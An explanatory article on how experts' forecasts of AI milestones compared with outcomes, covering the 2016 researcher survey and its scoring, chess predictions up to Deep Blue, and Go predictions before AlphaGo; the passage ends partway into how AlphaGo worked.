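# Expert predictions of when AI would match humans at games, translation and driving, and how they fared

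## What a milestone forecast says and how it is scored

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have published predictions of when machines would reach milestones such as beating the world chess champion, translating as well as a person, or driving a car without a human driver. A milestone is a stated level of performance on a task, usually measured against people. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with the outcomes and see how wrong the experts were, and in which direction. The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If experts' dates are usually too early, a reader should move their remaining dates later, and vice versa. If the errors fall in both directions with no clear pattern, the reader can keep the dates but put a wider range around them.

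Neither the size nor the direction is easy to read off, because the same date can refer to quite different events.

### Demonstration, feasibility and wide use

In telephone banking, a lab might demonstrate on stage a program that answers one call and replaces one lost card. A demonstration needs to work only once, under conditions the lab chose. Feasibility means that a well-funded lab could build a system that handles the full range of calls as well as human operators do, even if no lab has done so. Wide use means that banks have handed their calls over to such systems, which depends on price, regulation and customers' patience as well as on the technology.

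Years can pass between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide use. A correct forecast of when the capability becomes feasible will therefore look too early to a reader who waits for wide use, and a correct forecast of wide use will look too late to a reader who counts the first demonstration.

Forecasters can also be right about AI's performance and wrong about its consequences within a single year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews forecasts the group collected in 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public.

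### What forecasters commit themselves to

Some of the best-known forecasts are remarks, made to a journalist or in a lecture. A remark names a task and a date and seldom anything more. Its author has given no probability and no test, and can later explain that the task meant something harder or easier than people supposed. A bet is firmer, since the two sides must agree on a condition, a deadline and some way of settling disputes. The odds carry information too: someone who takes an even-money bet for the money should think the chance of winning at least 50%. (People also bet for publicity.)

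A trend line extends a measured series, such as a program's playing strength, until it reaches the human level. The forecaster commits to that measure and to the claim that progress will continue at the same rate, but gives no probability unless the line has error bars. In a survey, many people state probabilities, but no respondent is individually accountable for the result. Forecasters commit themselves most in a scored tournament, where the organisers write down criteria for resolution, the judgement of whether an event has happened, and the forecasters know beforehand how they will be scored.

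A forecast without a stated probability is hard to score. The researcher Miles Brundage ran into this problem when he reviewed his own forecasts of how well programs would play Atari video games. To score them, he would have had to put numbers on levels of confidence that he had left implicit, and he considered asking other people to do this to reduce his bias. Most remarks about future AI from the 1950s onwards have the same problem. A historian can say that the predicted date passed without the event, but not how surprised the forecaster should have been.

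### The 2016 survey

The most useful set of milestone forecasts comes from a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. They answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

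Most of the respondents worked in universities. On average, respondents had fewer citations (about 2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of authors who did not reply. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. The sample leans somewhat towards junior researchers, but this may not matter much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected machines to surpass people at all tasks.

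The questionnaire asked about the feasibility of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw four, drawn at random, and at least 24 people considered each milestone. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the research group behind the survey, respondents were told to count a task as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, build a system for it in less than a year. They were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A separate set of questions, about whole occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, came with a similar instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption," according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

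The survey had two forms of milestone question, and each respondent saw only one. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The middle figure is 20 years on the AI Impacts page but 25 in the paper.) Both forms elicit points on a curve of probability rising over time, and a consistent person's answers would fit the same curve either way.

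Respondents gave different forecasts depending on which form of the question they got, though the forms were assigned at random, each to half the sample. For telephone banking, the median answers to the fixed-probability question were 3 years for a 10% chance, 6 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%, whereas the median answer to the fixed-years question was a 40% chance within 10 years. AI Impacts says the fixed-years form consistently produces later dates. Levermore (2023), who scored the milestone forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks "consistently" is too strong, because he sampled ten milestones and found later forecasts in five, the same in three and earlier ones in two. The effect appeared again in the 2023 survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, calls it large for the job of retail salesperson.

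Each of these figures is a raw median, the middle answer to one form of the question, with nothing fitted to it. The dates newspapers quote are usually aggregate forecasts, which require two further steps.

Grace and colleagues first turned each respondent's three answers into a continuous curve. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable parameters that set how soon and how steeply it rises. For each person they chose the parameters by least squares, which means making the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone is feasible within t years, and there are N people, the combined curve is

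F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the aggregate forecast is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. They pooled both question forms in this average because they knew of no clear evidence about which form is more accurate. Their paper calls the result a "median", which invites confusion with the raw median. For telephone banking the raw median from the fixed-probability form is 6 years and the aggregate forecast is 8.2.

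Averaging can produce a forecast that most respondents disagree with. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone within ten years at 95%, 30% and 25%. The mean is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is ten years, although two of the three think the milestone unlikely by then. Adamczewski compared the mean with the median curve on the 2023 data and found a large difference. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, so it looks more confident. The choice of a gamma curve matters less. It has two parameters, so in general it cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and in the worst cases it fits two and misses the 10% or the 90% answer. But replacing it with curves that match every answer barely moved the aggregate.

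Changing the wording of the event can matter more than all of this. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The aggregate forecasts were 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey's fourth round, still shows a gap, with 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, from answers collected in December 2024. In the first round, the date for all tasks was 2061. Researchers have changed their minds since then, but we can't tell whether they were right in 2016 or are right now, because the event has not resolved.

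### Deciding whether a milestone has arrived

Feasibility is hard to resolve because outsiders can't see what a lab could build within a year if it wanted to. Levermore instead asked whether any AI system had publicly done the task. To allow for the year a lab might need, he compared what AI had done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half. The lack of a public success is only weak evidence that a task is infeasible, so his rule tends to count feasible milestones as unmet and make the respondents' forecasts look too early. Levermore acknowledges this and calls his judgements somewhat subjective. His 90% interval for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15 out of 32.

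Telephone banking shows how much the score depends on these choices. Levermore judged the milestone unmet in February 2023. The raw median from the fixed-probability form had put its 50% date in mid-2022, so that forecast looks like a miss. But a lab has up to a year to build what is feasible, so on a strict reading the forecast could not fail until mid-2023. The aggregate forecast put the 50% date in 2024, so the milestone was not yet due when Levermore judged it.

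### What a 50% date promises, and the Brier score

A 50% date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. This is easy to forget when a date is given without its probability. For example, the survey paper's abstract states only that researchers predict AI will outperform humans at working in retail "by 2031".

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur, and about half of all milestones should arrive after their 50% dates. The 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones a 50% date within ten years. If they were well calibrated, about ten of those 20 should arrive after their 50% dates.

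Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can achieve it by being vague. The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here are three invented forecasts, all for the same deadline:

| Invented milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
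| Program wins a card tournament | 80% | Happened (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Robot folds a shop's laundry | 50% | Did not happen (0) | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Program writes a hit musical | 10% | Did not happen (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps sum to 0.30, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.10. If the musical had been a hit, its squared gap would have been (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and that one confident mistake would have raised the score to 0.37 despite the two reasonable forecasts.

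Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means that the forecaster gave 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything that did not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, a natural baseline for someone with no knowledge of the subject. Picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average, so a score between 0.25 and 0.33 is worse than answering 50% every time. Levermore gives a score of 0.21 for the survey's milestones. Brundage, who attached probabilities to his forecasts for 2017, scored 0.22, which he calls slightly better than chance but not great in his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018).

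However, a score near 0.25 does not prove ignorance. Staff at Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post probability forecasts, point out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score badly on questions whose true probabilities are close to 50%. If the true chance of an event is p, such a forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.21 at 70%. Luck also affects the score. The Metaculus community scored 0.207 on 64 AI questions. When the staff simulated those questions assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. The survey has half as many milestones, so small differences between Brier scores in this field deserve little weight.

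### From single misses to a direction

The Brier score also has no sign. A forecaster who is always too early and one who is always too late can score the same. To find a lean, one has to count arrivals on either side of the 50% dates, or do as Levermore did and rescore the forecasts with every waiting time stretched or shortened by a fixed factor. (Neither change improved the survey's score.)

A single early or late arrival is almost no evidence that a forecaster tends to predict too late or too early, since a well-calibrated forecaster's milestone is as likely to arrive before its 50% date as after it. Ten late arrivals out of ten would be much stronger evidence. If the milestones were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see all ten arrive late once in 1,024 times, and eight or more arrive late about 5% of the time.

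Milestones are seldom independent, though. One advance in method can bring forward many related tasks, so five early arrivals that all depend on better language models are closer to one surprise than to five. The misses do seem to cluster by type of task. Levermore judged that by early 2023 AI had moved faster than the respondents expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

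The result also depends on when the forecasts are scored. If experts gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, then seven years after the survey it can already have arrived early, but it cannot yet be late. Counting only the milestones reached so far will make experts look too cautious until the forecast dates for the slower ones have passed.

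## Chess: forecasts from the 1950s to 1997

Chess has one of the longest runs of dated forecasts in AI, and most of them concern when a computer would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in May 1997, winning a six-game match against Garry Kasparov. The forecasts date from 1957 to 1995, so they show how experts' errors changed as the programs improved.

### Ten years, from 1957

The earliest forecasters gave no dates. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a program that would look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached. He thought it might be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race", though a careful and proficient player would almost certainly beat it (quoted in Wall, 2020, *Computer Chess Timeline*).

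In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. The paper is the text of an after-dinner address that Simon gave to operations researchers on 14 November 1957 on behalf of them both. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the address, including the evidence behind the forecast. One program could discover proofs of theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several others knew "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were still very few.

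The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance of Simon's who had read about the pair's chess program and laughed at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

### Levy's bets

In August 1968 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. He told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year at the time, offered to bet £500 that it would not. McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half the bet.

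Others joined the bet later, as Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to bet on five years, but Levy talked him into ten because five would be unfair to Papert. Papert and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki each put in £250 and Michie added another £250, bringing the total to £1,250.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, against a program called Chess 4.7. It could calculate a short way ahead very reliably, so Levy made moves whose purpose lay further ahead than it could search. He won 3.5–1.5. His one loss came in the fourth game, when he was comfortably ahead and decided to see what would happen if he played sharp, tactical chess. McCarthy paid up and said he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and the progress had all come from brute force, meaning fast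 search through enormous numbers of positions. (Kozdrowicki never paid.)

Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match for another five years. He won that bet too, beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0, although he thinks one of the games may have been a forfeit after a hardware failure. He made no more bets. In December 1989 Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

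Levy bet only that programs would not overtake him by a deadline, so he could win without knowing when they would. In 1973 he seems to have expected them to need a very long time. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him speculating that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he was sure that a computer would be champion in due course.

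### What Dreyfus and Hofstadter wrote

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He was criticising the programs of the time, two years before Simon and Newell's deadline, and made no prediction, though he is often quoted as having said that computers would never play good chess. Dreyfus lost to the MIT program Mac Hack in 1967, and people have told the story ever since as if the game had refuted a forecast.

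In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no, labelling this speculation. He added that some programs might beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". He expected them to have general intelligence, and perhaps to get bored with chess. He therefore ruled out only a champion that could do nothing except play chess, which is what Deep Blue turned out to be. McCarthy, though optimistic about the date, had made a similar assumption when he bet on an intelligent program.

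### Why a straight line worked

Chess players have had a common scale of strength since the physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system. A player with a lead of D rating points should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players score 0.5 each, and a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76. The formula also works backwards. Levy's 3.5 points from five games against Chess 4.7 is a score of 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. (Levy thought the true gap was 200 or more, since he had thrown away the fourth game.) A beginner has a rating of about 800. Keene (1986), in *Magic numbers*, quotes Elo's own categories, which put contenders for the world championship above 2,600.

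A single rating scale was useful to forecasters because progress along it was fairly regular. The strength of brute-force chess programs depended heavily on computer speed. Looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to search by a roughly constant factor, so a computer that is faster by that factor can search one half-move deeper in the same time. Because computer speeds grew by a roughly constant percentage each year, search depth grew by a roughly constant amount, and ratings rose with it. One contributor to an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), put the value of an extra half-move at about 200 points.

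Doubling a computer's speed still raised its rating near the top, but by less. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, estimates that each doubling added about 40 points above a rating of 2,500. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that the usual estimate had since fallen from 50 points to about 30. Specialists in the early 1980s could not be sure that the gains would continue. mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, passed on a report that Ken Thompson, co-designer of the champion machine Belle, thought brute force might have hit a "brick wall". In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

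A forecaster in the 1980s could have extrapolated from chess ratings to estimate when a program would match the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program of 1957 at about 800. Belle reached 2,250 on the US scale in 1983, a gain of 1,450 points in 26 years, or about 56 a year. Kasparov's peak rating was 2,851 on the international scale, and Levy estimated that US ratings ran about 150 points higher, so the target is roughly 3,000 on the US scale. At the same rate, programs would gain the remaining 750 points in 13.4 years and reach the target in 1996.

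The method gets within several years of the right answer, and any closer match is partly luck. Nobody in 1983 knew how high Kasparov's rating would climb, and assuming a champion rated 2,700, about the level of the best players then, moves the date from 1996 to 1994. The starting rating of 800 comes from a graph with no stated sources. AI Impacts found that estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s commonly ran from 800 to 1,200, and starting from 1,200 moves the 1996 date to about 2002.

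Simon and Newell's forecast required programs to improve from 800 to at least 2,600 points in ten years. That is 180 points a year, more than three times their actual rate of improvement up to 1983.

### Forecasts from 1986 to 1995

Levy published his own extrapolation in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). Thirty years later, in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he wrote that it had predicted 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. There is some reason to doubt this, because Whitley, summarising a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn, says that Levy's 1986 graph of program ratings from 1967 to 1985 pointed to 1994. The two dates may refer to slightly different events, since reaching a champion's rating is not the same as winning a match. Either is a good forecast from 1986, but the claim that Levy predicted the exact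 year relies on his own later account.

Levy doesn't seem to have trusted his graph for long. In a poll reported in the same book, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton predicted when a program would defeat the world champion. According to Phelps and Whitley, the mean answer was 2005, excluding those who said never, and the median looked to be about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought and later Deep Blue, said 1994, while Levy said 2014.

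At the time of the poll, machines had only just begun to beat grandmasters. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Deep Thought beat one that November. Kasparov won both games of a short match against Deep Thought in October 1989, and experts disagreed about how soon a computer would beat the world champion. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reports that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. On the conference panel *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Tony Marsland thought it reasonable to assume that the champion would lose a 12-game match within 25 years. Jonathan Schaeffer said on the same panel that conventional methods would be inadequate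 to beat the champion "for a long time to come", even on much faster machines.

Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, also moved his forecast later. He had said 2000 in the Edmonton poll, but by March 1993 he suspected it would be between 2010 and 2020. His program could not search deeply enough to tell whether a pawn that had got past the enemy pawns, but had no friendly pawn beside it, would win the game or be lost. He could usually tell at a glance. Hyatt's detailed knowledge of chess programs' weaknesses, which a trend line does not capture, made his forecast less accurate.

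The best-known successful extrapolation is in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say that Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that it would pass Kasparov's level in 1997. This forecast looked two years ahead, which made it much easier than the one Levy attempted in 1986.

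Extrapolators could still go wrong by misjudging the hardware. Robinson started from Deep Thought, which searched 500,000 positions a second in 1990, allowed for a 30-fold gain from better chips and a 250-fold gain from running many processors together, and arrived at a machine rated near 3,000 within five years. Deep Blue came two years after that five-year window and searched about 200 million positions a second, a nineteenth of what Robinson had thought possible. The rule that each doubling of speed adds 40 rating points held up better. Deep Blue was 400 times as fast as Deep Thought, which is between eight and nine doublings, or about 350 points. Added to a rating of 2,500, that gives 2,850, almost exactly Kasparov's peak.

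### Deep Blue and the size of the errors

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997. One extra win in six games is not enough to show that it was the stronger player. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. AI Impacts estimates that a program's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006, based on a Swedish list that never included Deep Blue. By that test, the trend lines that reached Kasparov's level in the mid-1990s were about a decade too early. Most of the forecasters had a match in mind, though, so 1997 is the fairer date for judging them.

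In the table, a plus sign means the event came later than forecast. The percentage is the error divided by the wait the forecaster expected. The two bets concern Levy's own defeat, in December 1989, and the other rows concern the world champion's.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Error in years | Share of forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | +29.5 | +295% |
| McCarthy's bet against Levy | 1968 | 1978 | +11.3 | +113% |
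| McCracken's bet against Levy | 1979 | 1984 | about +6 | about +120% |
| Levy's graph, as Whitley reports it | 1986 | 1994 | +3 | +38% |
| Hsu, Edmonton poll | 1989 | 1994 | +3 | +60% |
| Median, Edmonton poll | 1989 | about 2000 | −3 | −27% |
| Levy, Edmonton poll | 1989 | 2014 | −17 | −68% |
| Marsland | 1991 | by 2016 | −19 | −76% |
| Hyatt (middle of his range) | 1993 | 2015 | −18 | −82% |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | 1997 | 0 | 0% |

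Marsland's row needs a caveat, because he said "within" 25 years and was therefore right, if very cautious.

After the match, Schaeffer wrote that the AI literature is "replete with optimistic predictions" about chess. This is a fair description of the forecasts up to 1979. Later forecasts erred in both directions, and several of the largest errors came from people who expected too little progress. Schaeffer's own forecast of "a long time" was arguably one of these errors, since the wait was six years.

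The percentages understate how badly the later sceptics did. A forecast that is too late can never be wrong by more than 100%, because the event cannot happen before the forecast is made, whereas a forecast that is too early can be wrong by any percentage. Dividing the longer wait by the shorter treats both kinds of error alike. Simon and Newell expected a wait of 10 years and the true wait was 39.5, so they were off by a factor of about four, which is also how Simon later described his error, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. In 1993 Hyatt expected a wait of about 22 years and the true wait was just over four, so he was off by a factor of about five in the other direction.

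Most of these forecasts are still known because someone found them striking, and Simon and Newell's is famous because it failed. The Edmonton poll is better evidence of what specialists as a group believed, and its median forecast was three years too late. No similar poll of chess specialists from the 1950s or 1960s has turned up. All the AI researchers who bet against Levy were too optimistic, but because they were willing to bet, they may have been more confident than their colleagues.

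## Go: the forecasts made before AlphaGo

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, sceptics argued that chess had been an easy target and that the real test was Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one. Recorded forecasts for Go had ranged from 2015 to 2097, and not all the forecasters had the same event in mind. Only some experts had expected to wait another decade, although people often cite the match as the moment when AI outran the experts.

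In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale that reaches at least 9 dan. A weaker player can put extra stones on the board before the game starts, roughly one for each amateur rank between the players. The size of this handicap is a convenient measure of how far programs lagged behind people when they had no realistic chance of winning an even game.

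### Why chess methods failed

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and expected a reasonable Go program to be harder to write than a chess program (quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). He gave no date, but computers did match humans at chess first.

Chess programs look ahead and score the positions they reach, and both steps are harder in Go. A player has about 40 legal moves in a typical chess position and 200 or more in a typical Go position. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore means examining about 2.6 million positions in chess (40⁴) and 1.6 billion in Go (200⁴). This handicap is serious but not crippling, since a computer fast enough to look 12 half-moves ahead in chess, with no shortcuts, could still look eight ahead in Go.

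Scoring positions was the bigger problem, according to *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues who wrote Go programs. A chess program can score a position usefully by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand. In Go, a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear until much later in the game. Strong players can judge this but can't explain their judgement to a programmer. As Levy complained in HuffPost, they say that one side has "better shape" but cannot put a number on it.

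### Forecasts made before 2006

Go programs of the 1990s were very weak. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals on even terms, and smaller prizes for winning with a handicap. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, according to the history on computer-go.info. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses a test game from August 1998 in which one of the top programs, David Fotland's Many Faces of Go, received a 29-stone handicap.

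Against this background, very long forecasts did not look silly. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast who did not write Go programs, told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". Many articles repeated the remark after AlphaGo, including Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*.

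Levy says he correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He says he then told "anyone who would listen" that programs would not reach world champion level until about 2035. As with chess, the evidence is Levy's own later account, though he had less reason to flatter himself here because he was reporting a mistake.

In 2014, Schaeffer recalled that ten years earlier he had not expected a program to beat the top Go players in his lifetime.

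Other people in 1997 expected faster progress. Finney (1997), in *Re*, reported to a mailing list that the August odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online game in which people bet on future events, implied about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. The date by which players thought this as likely as not was therefore somewhere before 2020, which is close to the truth.

The same year, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan, the level of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

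They settled the bet in London in the last days of December 2010, and Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. Judging by its rating, a stronger program called Zen would probably have beaten him, but its author did not let it take part. Tromp played Zen in a rerun in January 2012, about a year after winning the bet, and lost 3–1, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

### Monte Carlo tree search

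Between Tromp's bet and its settlement, programmers found a way to avoid scoring positions at all. Researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, to Go around 2005. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, which described an effective way to combine the sampling with a search tree, and a French team was working on a similar algorithm. The resulting technique, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

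1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves examined so far, choosing at each point the move most worth another try, until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the result, a win or a loss, to the record of every position along the path, and forget the random moves.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

The program estimates a move's value as the share of its simulated games that ended in a win. It therefore needs only the rules and a way to determine who won a finished game, although the better programs also used some Go knowledge to make the simulated moves less random.

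The difficult part is deciding which move is "most worth another try". A program that always picks the move with the best record so far may abandon a good move after two unlucky games, and a program that tries every move equally wastes most of its time. The standard rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations the move has had, w the number of those it won, N the number of simulations for the position as a whole, and c a constant that the programmer sets. The first term rewards success and the second rewards neglect. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has won 36 games of 60 and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, the first scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 and the second 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries the second next, despite its worse record. When time runs out, the usual choice is the move with the most wins, because 65,000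 wins out of 100,000 are safer evidence than 7 out of 10.

Go programs began to improve with faster hardware, which was the important change for forecasting. The best programs before 2006 gained little from it, so nobody could have extrapolated playing strength from computer speed, as Levy had done for chess. Monte Carlo programs did gain, because a faster computer runs more simulations.

Go programs improved quickly. In 2008 MoGo, a French team's program, ran on an 800-node supercomputer and beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone head start. By 2012 Zen could beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a head start of four stones, and in 2013 Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan with four stones, according to Wikipedia. On KGS, an online server where programs play people, Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, more than a rank a year. However, computer-go.info lists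 Zen at 3 dan in 2009, which would halve that rate.

Extending a straight line through the handicaps gives an even game against a top professional between 2015 and 2017, depending on whether the line is drawn to the four-stone win of 2012 or the one of 2013. I put little weight on this because the line rests on a handful of games, one of them played on a supercomputer, and it is easy to pick a measure that works once the answer is known. In 2014 Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years.

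### Forecasts from 2007 to 2015

Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue, forecast in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that someone could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He was right about the date but wrongly expected the machine to rely on brute force, as Deep Blue had.

Hsu calculated that two known techniques for discarding hopeless lines, used together, would cut the effective number of moves per turn to about its fourth root, or from 200 to 3.8 in Go. Deep Blue had used only the older technique, which cuts the number to its square root, about 6.2 in chess. He concluded that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue could search 12 half-moves ahead. Scoring each final position would still take a lot of computation, since working out which groups of stones survive might mean searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 further positions. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times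 as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from newer chips, another 100 from running 480 of them together, and a third 100 from ten more years of hardware progress.

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) cites this forecast and another from Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker. Bowling told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

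In May 2014, Coulom told Wired that a program might need about ten years to beat the best players, and added that he did not like making predictions. In his book *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also gave about a decade, if programs kept improving at their recent rate.

In the table, a minus sign means the event came earlier than forecast. Unless the row names another event, the forecast is for a program beating the best human players, which the table dates to March 2016.

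| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Error in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | before 1994 | No match win over a professional by 1994 | Correct | HuffPost |
| Levy | from 1994 | About 2035 | −19 | HuffPost |
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | −81 or more | New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | Event happened | Finney |
| Tromp | 1997 | No program beats him in a match before 2011 | Correct | computer-go.info |
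| Schaeffer | about 2004 | Not in his lifetime | Wrong, no date given | IEEE Spectrum |
| Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years | Correct | IEEE Spectrum |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | +1 | Brundage |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | −8 | Wired, cited by Brundage |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024, if the trend held | −8 | *Superintelligence* |
| Bowling | 2015 | Within five years | Correct | Brundage |

Lee had been the leading player of the previous decade, but a strict reader might date the milestone to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Using that date would change each forecast's error by about a year but would not alter the verdict on any of them.

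All the large errors came from people who expected too little progress. Hut and Coulom predicted dates more than 70 years apart, but were about equally wrong by the measure used for chess, which divides the longer of the predicted and actual waits by the shorter. Hut expected a wait of 100 years and it took under 19, while Coulom expected ten and it took under two, so each was off by a factor of more than five.

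However, as with chess, the forecasts people still cite are not a fair sample. Brundage, for example, cited Yamashita's and Bowling's forecasts to argue that AlphaGo was less of a surprise than people claimed. Cook's survey would be better evidence, and Tromp thought its answers were too optimistic. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go before AlphaGo.

### How AlphaGo worked

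AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of millions of internal connections.

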